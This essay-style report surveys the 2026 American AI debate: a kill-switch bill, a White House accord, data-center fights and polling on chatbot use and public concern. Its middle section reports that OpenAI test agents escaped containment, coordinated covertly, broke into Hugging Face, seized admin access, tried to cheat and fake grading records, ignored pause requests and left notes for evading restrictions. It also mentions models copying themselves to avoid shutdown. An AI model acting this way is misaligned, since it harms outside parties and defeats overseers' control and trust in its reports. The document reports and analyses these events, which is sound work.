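Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, soon after the Hugging Face incident. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records of them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* adds that companies could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation.

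Lieu answered the objection that the government already has the powers it needs by pointing to the Commerce Department's action on 12 June. The department used an export control directive to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it judged that their safeguards couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu complained that officials had to improvise with a trade rule and had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. This is a good argument for writing the procedure down beforehand, but it also shows that the government can act against a model without any new AI law if officials are willing to stretch an old one.

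Supporters of the bill want quite different things. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would let American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called it a step toward dealing with the risk of human extinction. They could both be right, since a working off switch would reassure customers and also help in an emergency.

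But a kill switch would be least useful in the kind of emergency that most worries Leahy, because a company can turn off a model on computers it controls but not a copy that has got onto someone else's. In the same press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid being shut down.

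### Whether the proposals became more concrete

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 proposed no particular measure. The open letter of that March included proposals much like those in the bills of 2026: new regulators, outside auditors and liability for harm. The bills also name a specific agency, such as the Commerce Department, and set out the powers it would have. A company could tell from the Kill Switch Act whom it would have to obey and what it might have to pay.

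Comparing a letter with a bill is unfair, however, because a bill has to spell out such details. The AI employees' letter of July 2026 was less definite than the open letter of 2023. Earlier bills were also detailed: SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The change is that detailed proposals now come from Congress, with sponsors in both parties, and that the strongest ones would let the government stop a release.

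The open letter was more specific than the bills about which systems to restrict. It called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the bills would let the government block "dangerous" models and leave much of the work of identifying them to the new regulator's tests. This may be wise, because GPT-4 is now a weak model and a threshold written into law would soon be just as outdated. But it postpones the hardest question, which is what evidence should be enough to show that a model is too dangerous.

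The proposals also differ in when models would be checked. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, works well against misuse by customers, who can't use a model until its maker releases it. It protects less against a model that gets out of control during testing. Evaluators inside the company could catch that earlier, if the company shows them its unreleased models. The debate over when to check models is more concrete than the one over whether to pause AI.

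### The White House accord

The companies' only new national commitments are voluntary ones under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will be hired before they have standards to check against.

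Still, unlike the warnings of 2023, the accord gives the companies a deadline that outsiders can check. A president who opposes slowing AI down also got them to accept outside auditors, one of the open letter's main demands. This is more evidence that support for AI proposals doesn't split neatly by party. But the companies' promise is voluntary, so they can drop it when auditing becomes expensive or embarrassing.

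The accord's name makes the debate vaguer. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Elsewhere in the debate, the term refers to something that doesn't yet exist, so an official who announces rules for super intelligence may now be talking about a chatbot that answers tax questions.

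### Data centers

The fight over data centers is the most concrete part of the American debate. Residents can name the building, the rise in electricity bills they expect from its demand on the grid, and the permit they want their county to refuse. Opponents have also had the most success here. Local coalitions often stop projects, while the bills in Congress have stopped nothing so far.

But hardly any of this concerns how AI behaves. A data center would need the same land, power and water if its computers stored photos instead of running AI. A county board that refuses a permit has decided that the burden on residents is too great, and it can sensibly decide this without knowing whether an LLM can deceive its developers.

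People with opposite views of AI can therefore oppose the same data center. Someone who thinks AI is a fraud sees the center as a waste of electricity, while someone who expects AI to cause human extinction thinks it will help build the systems she fears. Beall and Leahy also support the same bill for different reasons, but both believe that AI is powerful enough to need an off switch, a belief that opponents of a data center don't have to share.

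Their objections deserve attention because higher bills hurt people now, and the costs fall on those who live nearby while the benefits go to users everywhere. But these objections are not evidence about misalignment, and a politician who promises cheaper electricity does not necessarily have a plan for controlling AI.

Refused permits could still affect the larger risks. One refusal probably just sends the project to another county or country. If enough communities refused, companies would have less computing power and AI might advance more slowly. But unlike the pause proposed in the open letter, this slowdown would come with no plan for writing safety rules, and it would affect careful and careless companies alike.

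A researcher who counted every concrete claim about AI would probably find a big improvement in the debate by 2026, but part of it would come from arguments about data centers and electricity bills rather than AI risk.

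## How the public debate handled the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. For once, people who fear AI and people who dismiss it were arguing about the same event. Five weeks later, they could check their claims against detailed reports.

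Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many experts suspected a foreign government. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. A week later OpenAI added details, and Hugging Face released a 23-page report that a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared to a science fiction novel.

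The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their text. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack.

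### A warning come true

Many people who worry about misalignment saw the incident as what they had predicted. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) called it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long feared. AI models had behaved alarmingly before, but researchers had caught them in controlled tests. This time the models harmed another company, and the people running the test didn't notice for days. If OpenAI couldn't contain these models, the argument goes, nobody should assume it can contain stronger ones.

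The August reports mostly support this reading, and OpenAI adopted the phrase "warning shot". Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test.

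The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to gain power. Many already had a correct answer to their test question but believed that the grading program would reject it because of how they had got it. They were wrong about the program, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and well under a tenth of them ever used the message board.

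The incident is strong evidence that current systems can be misaligned in ways that harm outsiders. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would take far more capable systems pursuing a more dangerous goal than passing a test.

### The dismissals Newton received

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, posted on the social network Bluesky about a Reuters story from late July. An OpenAI agent had reportedly left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around the company's restrictions. The hostile replies took Newton aback, and he answered them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. (He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.)

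Some people told Newton that the incident was a marketing stunt, since a company that depends on investors gains from seeming to have a frighteningly powerful model. He called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, and law enforcement was involved. He thought it slightly more plausible that OpenAI was presenting a real security failure as proof of its models' ability, but he doubted that the benefit could outweigh the risk of having a model that attacks other companies.

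The theory that the incident was a stunt was weak from the start. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so staging it would have required OpenAI to commit a crime against a partner or Hugging Face to file a false report. The theory became weaker in August, when OpenAI admitted that it had missed early signs of trouble and put its largest planned training run on hold. Still, a company can exploit an embarrassing incident that it did not stage. At the Black Hat security conference that month, an OpenAI engineering lead called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security".

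Other replies accused Newton of a category error. One user wrote that an AI agent has no intentions and that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Newton had some sympathy with this, because talk of a model's values can make people forget that a company built it. But he answered that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

The prompt alone doesn't explain the attack. According to the reports, OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises with specified targets, and one agent reasoned that Hugging Face was not among them. Whether an agent has intentions in the human sense is a separate question, and answering it wouldn't help Hugging Face predict whether another break-in is likely.

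One user offered a different explanation, that the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton replied that if stories about dangerous AI can make AI dangerous, people should worry more. The August evidence points instead to what the model was rewarded for in training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it.

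Newton thought all these arguments encouraged people to stop thinking about AI. That is a fair description of the replies he quoted, but they came from anonymous Bluesky users and were easier to rebut than the arguments security specialists made.

### An ordinary failure of management

Some of these specialists saw the incident as a badly run test. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the system had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the system well. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blamed OpenAI for its weak protections and Hugging Face for a vulnerable database.

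Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, wrote that the newest details "cut against the panic" and made the attacker look more like a bear than a mastermind. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, had said that "the front door was left open", but he was referring to some of the accounts the models had used on other services, so his remark is weaker evidence about Hugging Face itself.

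OpenAI's August account confirmed much of this criticism. The company had not applied the protections it uses for its public products, and its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimated that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious the agents' behavior was.

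Woodward's claim that the system did what OpenAI asked holds up less well. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in the same article that people use "rogue" to mean either having malicious goals or going far beyond what the developer intended. The system wasn't rogue in the first sense, but it was in the second, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Much of the disagreement over the word disappears once people say which sense they mean.

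Bad management and misalignment are also compatible explanations. Better containment would have stopped the model, but containment was only necessary because the model was misaligned. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, accepted both explanations. He thought OpenAI should have isolated its test environment from the outside world, and he expected people to look back on the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety".

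Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, thought the companies seemed to be blaming the model. Some headlines went further than OpenAI had. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* both attributed the idea of a rogue model to OpenAI, whose announcement of 21 July doesn't contain the word "rogue". But Klingebiel had a point, because the announcement emphasized how determined the models were, and it was not until August that OpenAI described the warning signs it had missed.

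### Patel's three civilizations

Within days of the August reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a very popular retelling on X. Marcus (2026) quotes its opening in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. The opening describes "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations" that arise at OpenAI over three months. Each is wiped out, and the last ends up "taking over part of OpenAI itself".

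Patel's account fits OpenAI's timeline only loosely. The first message dates from 12 May, and OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July, a little over two months later. According to OpenAI's summary, the security team cleared a message board in early July, largely by accident, and agents soon rebuilt it. That single wipe is hard to reconcile with three civilizations. They weren't entirely secret either, since one team had noticed the activity in May. Patel's most dramatic claim is closer to the truth, because the agents did gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

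The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected mainly to Patel's language. Patel had written that agents "became giddy with excitement", that they died, and that people debated whether the agents were sacrificing themselves. Seth answered that agents are not alive and experience nothing. He thought such language would distract people from OpenAI's poor containment, mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Marcus agreed, and said the essay mixed good material with much worse material in a way that kept readers from telling them apart.

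Patel and Seth then argued about it on X. Patel's wording was closer to the evidence than Seth's examples suggest. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board, and Wijk and colleagues say that agents often "expressed great excitement". But Patel was wrong to infer what the agents felt from what they wrote, because the reports can't show their feelings.

Seth overreached in the other direction when he wrote that agents do what their code tells them to, "just as water finds its way down a slope". Nobody wrote code telling them to attack Hugging Face, and some agents joined in while others refused. He also denied that agents want things or figure things out. But an engineer trying to prevent another attack has to be able to say that the agents were trying to learn how the grading program worked, which describes what they did without implying that they were conscious.

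Patel's word "civilization" suggests far more order than the agents showed. OpenAI used the milder terms "swarm" and "ecosystem", and added that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

### Whether reporters repeated the industry's story

On 25 October, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) took the criticism further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He argued that reporters and researchers had panicked because they believed AI companies' claims about the power of their agents. He complained about a *Time* writer who warned of AI forming its own societies, and about Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who saw evidence of "a whole emergent AI society". He doubted that journalists would trust companies in any other industry so readily.

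He was right that most of the evidence came from OpenAI, and right to stress the limits on the independent investigation, which left open how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the damage went. In July, journalists widely repeated OpenAI's preliminary explanation that the models were trying to steal the test's answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grading program worked.

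But Higgins made a worse mistake of his own when he wrote that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do". Two months earlier, both August reports had said that OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. He also argued that the agents were not really cheating or hacking, although they had discussed at length how to cheat. And the "industry narrative" he warned about included OpenAI's admission that it had missed warning signs and left its monitoring off, which would be unusual in advertising.

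The table compares some other claims with the August reports. Jared Kubin is a hedge fund investor who mocked Patel's essay.

| Claim | August reports |
|---|---|
| One or two agents attacked Hugging Face (early belief) | About 700 agents took part |
| OpenAI didn't notice for several days (Newton) | True of the attack, but one team had seen warning signs in May |
| The agents "selected a leader" and had "kamikaze" members (Representative Lieu) | One agent handed out many of the tasks, and some risked failing their own tests to help the group, but there is no account of a selection |
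| The agents got in with access keys that people had left exposed online (Kubin) | True of the first step, but they also found software flaws that nobody had known about |

These errors favour different sides. Early accounts greatly understated the number of agents, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) pointed out, while some later accounts made the agents sound more organised than they were.

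### How the commentators did on the six tests

The debate was unusually concrete. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of OpenAI's announcement, AI executives were demanding specific information, including how the model had "rationalized" its behaviour. Bailey asked when OpenAI had learned of the escape and whether the models had got into any other companies' systems. Both questions had answers by the end of August. An alert on 19 July had led OpenAI to the attack, and the models had used four accounts on other services. Even the theory that the incident was a stunt was specific enough for later evidence to count against it. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) went through the new reports and asked what was still missing.

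Accuracy was mixed, but the companies corrected themselves in public. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argued that dated corrections are a good sign, because readers can see what a company knew at each point and what changed.

How much the incident should have changed someone's mind depends on what they had doubted. The attack would have been almost impossible if LLMs could do little more than chat, so anyone who believed that should have stopped believing it. But the attack is only somewhat more likely in a world where AI will eventually cause extinction than in one where it won't, so it should have raised estimates of that risk much less.

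Few people said they had changed their minds. On the day of the announcement, mountainofmeat (2026), a user of a privacy forum, admitted in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* to "underestimating the amount of damage a misaligned model could do". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon "seems spooked".

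Companies with something to sell saw the incident as confirming what they already believed. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. But when OpenAI first announced its involvement, he had said that it proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI. Nvidia soon led dozens of companies in an alliance to develop open tools for cyberdefence. Safety advocates concluded the opposite, that open models will be especially dangerous once they can carry out similar hacks, because users can remove their safeguards.

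Delangue did have new evidence. Bailey reported that safety filters on American models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to investigate the attack, so the company turned to an open Chinese model. The advocates were arguing about what future open models might do. Both sides could be right, and a careful debate would have addressed how to give defenders access without giving it to everyone.

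Commentators engaged with their opponents better than in many AI disputes. Newton conceded something to most of the people he answered, and Seth began by granting that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". Opinion also didn't divide neatly by party. Bailey, writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, and Lieu, a Democrat, both treated the incident as a serious warning. Most of these commentators write about AI for a living, so their attention to the incident is weak evidence of whether people give AI the right priority.

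Corrections don't seem to have spread reliably. Seth's objection had 685,000 views by the time Marcus reproduced it, but not everyone who views a post reads it, and nobody knows how many of the views came from people who had believed Patel. Seth's post also displayed the start of Patel's, so some people probably first read about the civilizations in the correction. Higgins still got a central fact wrong in October, which suggests that the August findings hadn't fully reached even those who wrote about the subject.

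### What the public knew

Newton was struck by how many educated people seemed to dismiss AI safety, but people who reply angrily to a post are not a representative sample of educated people. The arguments over Patel's essay were among people who follow AI closely, and most Americans may never have seen them.

It isn't clear how many people heard of the incident. The main results of that autumn's national polls cover how worried people were, not what they knew. In Quinnipiac University's poll, for example, 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Before the incident, 74% of the registered voters in a Caltech survey had heard of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compared with at least 92% for each of the biggest technology companies. Far fewer had probably heard of Hugging Face.

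In October Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of powerful models evading human control was becoming "a more pressing concern". The incident and Coxon's resignation in September, which reached a very large audience, may each have contributed to this concern. A poll could separate their effects only by asking people what they had heard about each.

There is a little evidence about how people respond to hearing about the incident. In July and August the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who rated them as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It starts with present problems such as lost jobs, moves on to the Hugging Face incident and ends with possible catastrophes.

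These were focus groups, and the firm was looking for persuasive messages, so the results don't show what people conclude on their own. The message also mentions the model's "deception", and a listener could easily imagine something worse than what Wijk and colleagues found. In the cases they saw, agents tried to fake the records of their work to fool the automated grading program, not people.

The incident is only indirect evidence about the wide release of AI, because it happened during internal testing and the model mainly responsible was never meant for the public. Nobody could have discovered the problem by chatting with ChatGPT. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, and found that they could reduce the tendency to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100. People who judge AI by the product they use are therefore judging a version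 much less prone to this behavior than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

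## Whether wide release was the cause

Americans became more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and journalists covered AI with more alarm. The release could have caused this in two ways. People may have tried a chatbot and changed their minds, which is how supporters of iterative deployment expect society to learn. Or the release may have led to news coverage, public warnings and a race between companies, which changed the minds of people who had never used a chatbot. Opinion may also have shifted for reasons that have little to do with ChatGPT, such as distrust of technology companies.

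Some of the explanations usually offered instead of ChatGPT's release therefore partly depend on it. For example, if excitement over ChatGPT led people to write and sign the open letter of March 2023, and the letter frightened its readers, then the release helped cause the fear even though using a chatbot did not.

### What each cause would predict

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
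|---|---|
| Using chatbots | People who start using one change their views more than similar people who don't, and opinion keeps moving as use spreads |
| Expert warnings | Concern jumps soon after a prominent warning, mostly about the danger it describes |
| News coverage | People who follow more news about AI change their views more, whether or not they use it |
| Fear for jobs | Concern rises most among workers whose jobs AI could do |
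| Distrust of technology companies | Concern follows trust in the companies and their regulators, even where the technology is the same |
| Particular incidents | Opinion moves suddenly on the matter in question and much less on AI in general |

The timing is evidence against chatbot use as the main cause of the rise in concern. In Pew's surveys, nearly all the rise came between 2022 and 2023, but Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use was still growing in 2026. If each new user had become more worried, concern should have kept rising. The burst of news and warnings in 2023 fits the timing better, although use could still matter if it worried some people and reassured others.

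Fear of job loss is common. It was the main fear in a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Distrust of AI companies is common too. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 13% trusted the heads of these companies "a lot" to make decisions about AI, and 34% didn't trust them at all. But neither poll shows whether distrust of the companies led to fear of AI or the reverse, and the answer may differ from person to person.

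Opposition to local data centers is the clearest example of opinion changing without any growth in use. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one in February and March and one in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both. Opposition rose sharply in those four months. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, and the share who used AI often fell from 38% to 34%. This pattern fits a dispute about data centers in particular, and there were protests over them in dozens of states at the time.

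### Before and after ChatGPT in Switzerland

Few researchers asked detailed questions about AI shortly before ChatGPT came out and repeated them afterward. Baumann, Urman and colleagues did so in Switzerland for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025). They surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, and weighted both samples to match the population on age, sex, language, education and politics.

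Participants considered seven decisions that an AI system might make: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, and chose how much control humans should have. The table gives some of the answers, averaged over the seven decisions.

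| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
| AI deciding is definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide | 18% | 26% |
| AI may decide if a human checks | 30% | 26% |
| AI may decide alone | 8% | 7% |

The last change is small enough to be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The Swiss had become less willing to let AI make important decisions and more insistent on human control. Most still wanted humans and AI to work together in some way.

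The survey provides little evidence about fear of extinction, because Baumann and colleagues told people before the questions to think of AI systems in use today, such as Alexa or facial recognition, and not of "unrealistic" machines like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

It also can't show that using ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that happened in between. In those seventeen months people tried chatbots, but AI's share of Swiss news also roughly tripled, members of parliament raised the subject more often, and scientists signed public warnings. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes, because no group missed one of them and got the others. An American survey on sentient AI has the same weakness. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that three measures of perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023.

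Using ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the whole Swiss change. In summer 2023, only 45% of the participants had ever tried it, and 15% used it regularly. If everyone else's views had stayed the same, the share wanting only humans to decide would have had to rise by about 17 points among those who had tried ChatGPT to produce the overall rise of 7.5 points. Many people who had never tried it probably changed their minds as well.

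Baumann and colleagues think the news played a major part, especially stories about chatbots inventing facts or showing bias, but they didn't measure what their participants had read.

### Whether the news changed minds

For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, the Dutch team of Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same people up to five times in 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites. They estimated each person's exposure to this coverage by multiplying how often that person read each outlet by how many articles it had run on ChatGPT in the previous four weeks. They calculated similar scores for how positive the articles were and how powerful they made ChatGPT seem.

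News helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the team's model predicts that 54% with high news exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% with low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, or on how much they expected it to change society. Over the year, people became slightly more positive about its influence and expected that influence to be smaller. The coverage didn't grow more negative either.

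This is stronger evidence than the Swiss comparison because Dubèl and colleagues took account of each person's earlier opinion. It still doesn't rule out an effect of news. People reported their reading habits only once, and nobody knows which articles they read, so the data could easily be too noisy to show a modest effect. The panel also shrank from 2,216 people to 750 with complete and usable answers.

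The Dutch and Swiss results can both be right, because someone may come to like ChatGPT for writing letters and also decide that no computer should rule on parole.

### Users and non-users

The Annenberg surveys group people by how often they had used AI in the past month: not at all (non-users), at most a few times (light users), or many times or almost every day (heavy users). The table shows the share of each group in the June and July 2026 survey that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

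| Negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's overall effect, but they expected harm to jobs and privacy just as often as people who never used it. They may see the same dangers but think the benefits outweigh them. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

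*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) explains why a single survey can't show whether using AI makes people more optimistic. Use may shape attitudes, but attitudes may also decide who uses AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) starts from the second possibility and uses people's worries about AI's effects on society to predict who uses it often. Heavy users also differ from non-users in how much they have heard about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of non-users.

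Comparing age groups gives the opposite result. Adults under 30 are more likely than those over 65 to be heavy users of AI (37% against 21%), but they are also more likely to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (47% against 30%). Neither comparison shows whether taking up a chatbot would make a particular person more or less pessimistic.

Asking twice doesn't solve the problem if people change groups in between. From spring to summer, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 47% to 40% among light users. People switching groups could explain this divergence, since the share of non-users in the population also grew, from 16% to 21%. If a light user who already expected a negative effect stopped using AI, the negative share would rise among non-users and fall among light users without her opinion changing. The Annenberg researchers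 could check this by following the people who answered both surveys, but their report gives only the overall changes for those people.

Results also depend on how a poll defines heavy users. Washington AI Network defines them as the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, and reports that two-thirds of them would support a local data center. Only 17% of Annenberg's heavy users would. The stricter definition may explain part of the gap, but the polls probably also differ in their samples or questions.

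### Giving people a chatbot

Random assignment prevents self-selection, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran such an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked both groups about AI, their jobs and politics after the tasks.

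The researchers had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would become more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. Instead, the ChatGPT group was seven to ten percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. The group was also five to eight points more likely to see benefits for themselves and in general. Their fear of losing their own jobs didn't change on average.

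This is the best evidence available on whether use changes beliefs about risk, and it suggests that concern has risen since 2022 despite chatbot use. But all the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although most used them rarely or never. They answered right after a session of about half an hour, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The tasks were also ones that ChatGPT does well, and the effect might have been different if participants had seen it make serious mistakes, such as inventing legal cases.

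The result also fits poorly with the theory that using AI makes people more reasonable about it. Getting help with an email tells people almost nothing about whether AI threatens humanity, so participants had little reason to change their minds about that. Their written answers at the end about AI and the labour market show some sign of better learning. Haslberger and colleagues found that the ChatGPT group wrote more about the technology's current limits, but only by about 1.4 percentage points.

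Other studies mostly have similar results, although few of them cover views on danger. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large software company in which regular use of AI coding tools made programmers find them more useful and enjoyable. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* reports on people who at first didn't know whether AI in healthcare would bring benefits. Almost three in ten of the ChatGPT users among them later said it would, about twice the share among non-users. These people chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, so self-selection is a problem again.

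*SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), a small study, found that some students became less afraid of AI after working with it, because they no longer thought it could take over their field. A couple of them had lost their fear before the course, after a bad experience with ChatGPT. These students' conclusion was true of a weak system, but it may not hold for the systems they will compete with after they graduate.

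*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) comes closest to showing the learning that supporters of wide release hope for. Scientists who worked with AI came to see more practical use in it but lowered their expectations of its speed and of how easily it would fit into their work. Users can test these beliefs. By contrast, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found that they grew more dependent on AI while their positive and negative feelings about it both faded. The study was small and had no comparison group, so this is only a hint that long use produces indifference rather than better judgement.

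### Similar products, different levels of concern

People in dozens of countries can use much the same chatbots, yet they worry about AI to very different degrees. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*. The median for the 25 countries surveyed was 34%, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. In a nine-country poll described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe.

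The chatbots alone therefore can't explain how worried a country is, but they could still have raised concern everywhere. If concern rose from 20% to 34% in one country after ChatGPT and from 36% to 50% in another, the release might have added 14 points in both, but a 2025 survey would show only the 16-point gap that existed before it. To test this, researchers would need surveys that asked the same question in many countries before and after the release.

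Trust in government may explain part of the difference. In an Ipsos poll of 23,000 adults in 30 countries, nervousness about AI seemed to go with distrust of the government's ability to regulate it (Booth, 2025, *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*). This fits the American evidence that Democrats lost confidence in regulation after the government changed. But English-speaking countries also share news, films and social media, and any of these could make people there more nervous.

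Switzerland allows a closer comparison, because its German and French speakers live under the same national government and can use the same chatbots but read different newspapers. Before ChatGPT, both groups rated AI in medical diagnosis at about 2.75 out of 5. By summer 2023, the German speakers' rating had fallen slightly to 2.63, and the French speakers' rating had fallen to 2.33. The gap was larger on who should decide to end a patient's therapy. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide rose from 30% to 56%, while the share of German speakers rose from 28% to 32%.

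Baumann and colleagues suggest that differences in news coverage partly explain this, but they didn't compare the coverage. The two groups may also differ in how they think about doctors or technology. Whatever the reason, something other than the product made one group react much more strongly than the other.

### What an hour of argument can do

The people who changed their minds at a Harvard event in March 2026 did so without needing a chatbot. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the danger of superintelligence, discussed it with Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that LLMs might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

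Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who knew least beforehand gained the most confidence.

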